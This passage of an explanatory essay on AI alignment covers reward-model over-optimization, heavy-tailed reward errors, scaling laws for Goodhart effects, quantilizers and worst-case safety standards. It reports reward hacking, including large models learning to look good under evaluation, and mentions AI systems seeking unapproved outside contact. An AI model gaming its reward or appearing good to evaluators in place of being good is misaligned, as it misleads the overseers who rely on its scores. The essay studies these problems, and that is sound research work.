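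The score looks trustworthy because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third is rare. Suppose a developer generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. Average quality is 0.74 with one response, 0.84 with four, 0.81 with ten and 0.47 with 100. A perfect optimizer always gives the third response, whose quality is 0.4. No weaker system can do worse, so the ideal optimizer is the worst case here, even though a little optimization raises average quality.

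Christiano's method partly avoids the gap between plans A and B, because his stories can include any plausible network, even a clumsy one. But the method covers only the failures that someone thinks of, and he does not expect it to prove safety.

### How rare the extreme errors are

Developers often train language models on an imperfect score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which output people prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error.

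*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result of very strong optimization depends on the tail of the error $X$, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. In the table, $V$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two kinds of error compared are independent of $V$ and both have variance 3. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

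| Score $U$ | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

A quarter of any score reflects the output's true quality when errors are normally distributed. With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from one enormous error, so the output is about as good as one picked at random. At a score of 3, though, heavy-tailed errors are less misleading than normal ones, so mild optimization would not reveal the problem.

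Developers usually also penalize a language model for drifting from its original behavior, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's outputs score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new model could score above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses, up from once in a trillion, and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 15, with a divergence of only about 0.02. If it instead scored above a million once in 100,000 responses, its average would rise just as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average with arbitrarily small divergence. Training won't necessarily produce such a model, but they think it could do something similar in some common setups, such as those that hold the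 divergence near a fixed target.

The way a system optimizes also matters. Best-of-$n$ can make a response at most $n$ times as likely, so with 1,000 tries a one-in-a-trillion response still comes up at most once in a billion. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-$n$ avoids the severe form of the problem for a class of heavy-tailed scores that excludes power laws like $1/t^3$.

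For optimization to be safe, the error must be independent of the true value as well as light-tailed. Suppose the score is exact except for outputs whose true value is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from those outputs, so selecting for high scores cannot push the expected value much above 1.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1 percent of the time would raise a model's average score by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13. They could not search every possible text, and they expect some future rewards to have heavier tails. Trading profits, for example, have heavier tails, and capping a reward based on them would leave a trading AI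 indifferent to very large losses.

### Measurements of over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the early measurements. Human ratings are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized language models against the imitations and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gold score closely followed

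$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fitted for each method. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.25, for instance, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses, and returns to zero at $d = 4$, or about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

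Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because with them a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

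A perfect optimizer of a flawed score could be extremely useful, no better than an untrained model, or much worse than one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls these the benign, weak and strong regimes of Goodhart's law. The worst-case bound requires harm to rise with optimization, which happens only in the strong regime. Gao and colleagues' models are in that regime past the peak of their curves, but the researchers warn against extrapolating to AI systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

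Later work found similar curves elsewhere and made the safe amount of optimization easier to estimate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, vary the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the reward model. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

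$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)},$$

where $K$ is the limit on divergence. Beyond about $\ln M$, more optimization brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. Raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 roughly doubles that safe limit and, by the formula, multiplies the gain by only 1.4. In experiments across that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters, the peak gains followed the predicted curve closely.

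Finding the peak is harder without a gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that large models rarely collapse when optimization goes too far and instead learn to look good under evaluation.

### Choosing at random from the top one percent

A designer can also build the limit into the agent. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a distribution $\gamma$ of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative frequencies from $\gamma$.

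Suppose $q$ is 0.01. Restricting the choice to 1 percent of the distribution makes each surviving action 100 times as likely as before and gives every other action a probability of zero. No action therefore becomes more than 100 times as likely. For any cost $C(a)$ that is never negative, whether or not the designers thought of it,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,C(a),$$

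where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, the quantilizer picks a disastrous action at most once in 10,000 choices. A maximizer picks one every time if it happens to have the highest utility.

Because the proof doesn't depend on the ranking, the bound holds even for a quantilizer that misjudges every utility, provided it samples correctly from the 1 percent it has chosen. A perfect optimizer came with no such guarantee for plans A and B. If plan B makes up a thousandth of ordinary behavior, the quantilizer picks it at most a tenth of the time.

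The guarantee still leaves a lot to the designers. MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of $\gamma$ and do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes three consecutive steps, each making up 1 percent of ordinary actions. It would happen by chance once in a million tries, but an agent that picks from the top 1 percent at every step could cause it every time. Sampling whole plans instead of single steps would again make the disaster at most 100 times as likely as it is by chance. The bound limits benefits too, so an agent that needs a one-in-a-trillion idea must use a tiny $q$, which allows harm to rise up to a trillionfold.

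The guarantee also fails if the effects missing from the utility function can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, as Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If half of people's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and half have an unmeasured harm of 1,000, the average unmeasured effect is zero, but the top 1 percent of actions by measured utility could all be harmful.

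Carey also tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, an agent that was supposed to hop earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only on the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on a pinball game, the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

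### Safe designs rejected and accidents missed

A worst-case standard can reject designs that are safe in practice. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power requires a key at least as long as the message. Ordinary encryption uses a short key, often of 128 bits, which such an eavesdropper could find by trying every possible key. A real machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Shannon's theorem therefore doesn't rule out short keys against real eavesdroppers, whose computing power is limited. Impossibility results about AI should be checked for the same assumption. If a proof that no design is safe relies on the AI having unlimited computing power, a safe design for a limited AI may still exist.

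Yudkowsky replies that nobody can be very confident about the limits of an advanced AI's power, so its safety should not depend on a guess about them. He accepts such guesses as a second line of defense. For example, developers who have designed an AI not to want unapproved contact with the outside world might also put its computers in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. His argument is persuasive when the stricter standard takes little effort to meet, as with an AI that pauses itself. It offers less guidance when no known design meets the standard, because developers then cannot use the standard to tell which design is safest.

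Christiano puts the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. If the search fails, he expects it to identify simple cases in which misalignment seems unavoidable, which would still be useful. Critics object that his stories involve unrealistic networks, such as one that predicts human behavior by simulating atoms. He answers that a method that fails on simple kinds of thinking is unlikely to work on complicated ones. He also discards stories that contradict known facts. For example, he dropped one version of the atom story because no computer can simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer itself, but he then found a more realistic version with the same failure.

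These replies do not cover harm that comes from an agent's weakness. A robot carrying hot coffee might bump into a child it hasn't noticed, and imagining the robot as omniscient hides that danger. In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Claude models kept treating real systems as simulated, a mistake an omniscient agent could not make. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's own opening example is the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated programs malfunctioned and lost $440 million in one day in 2012. No analysis of a perfect reward maximizer would have predicted that malfunction.

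A model of one optimizer also leaves out failures that arise from interactions between systems. Suppose ten trading programs each sell when prices fall by 2 percent. Each may be harmless alone, but together they can turn a small dip into a crash that none was designed to cause.

Christiano can fairly reply that he set out to prevent deception and resistance to correction, not every accident. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, has since described a plan that doesn't need a perfect optimizer. ARC would build an estimator of how often a model causes a catastrophe, make sure it stays accurate under adversarial pressure, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate could include accidents if the definition of catastrophe does.
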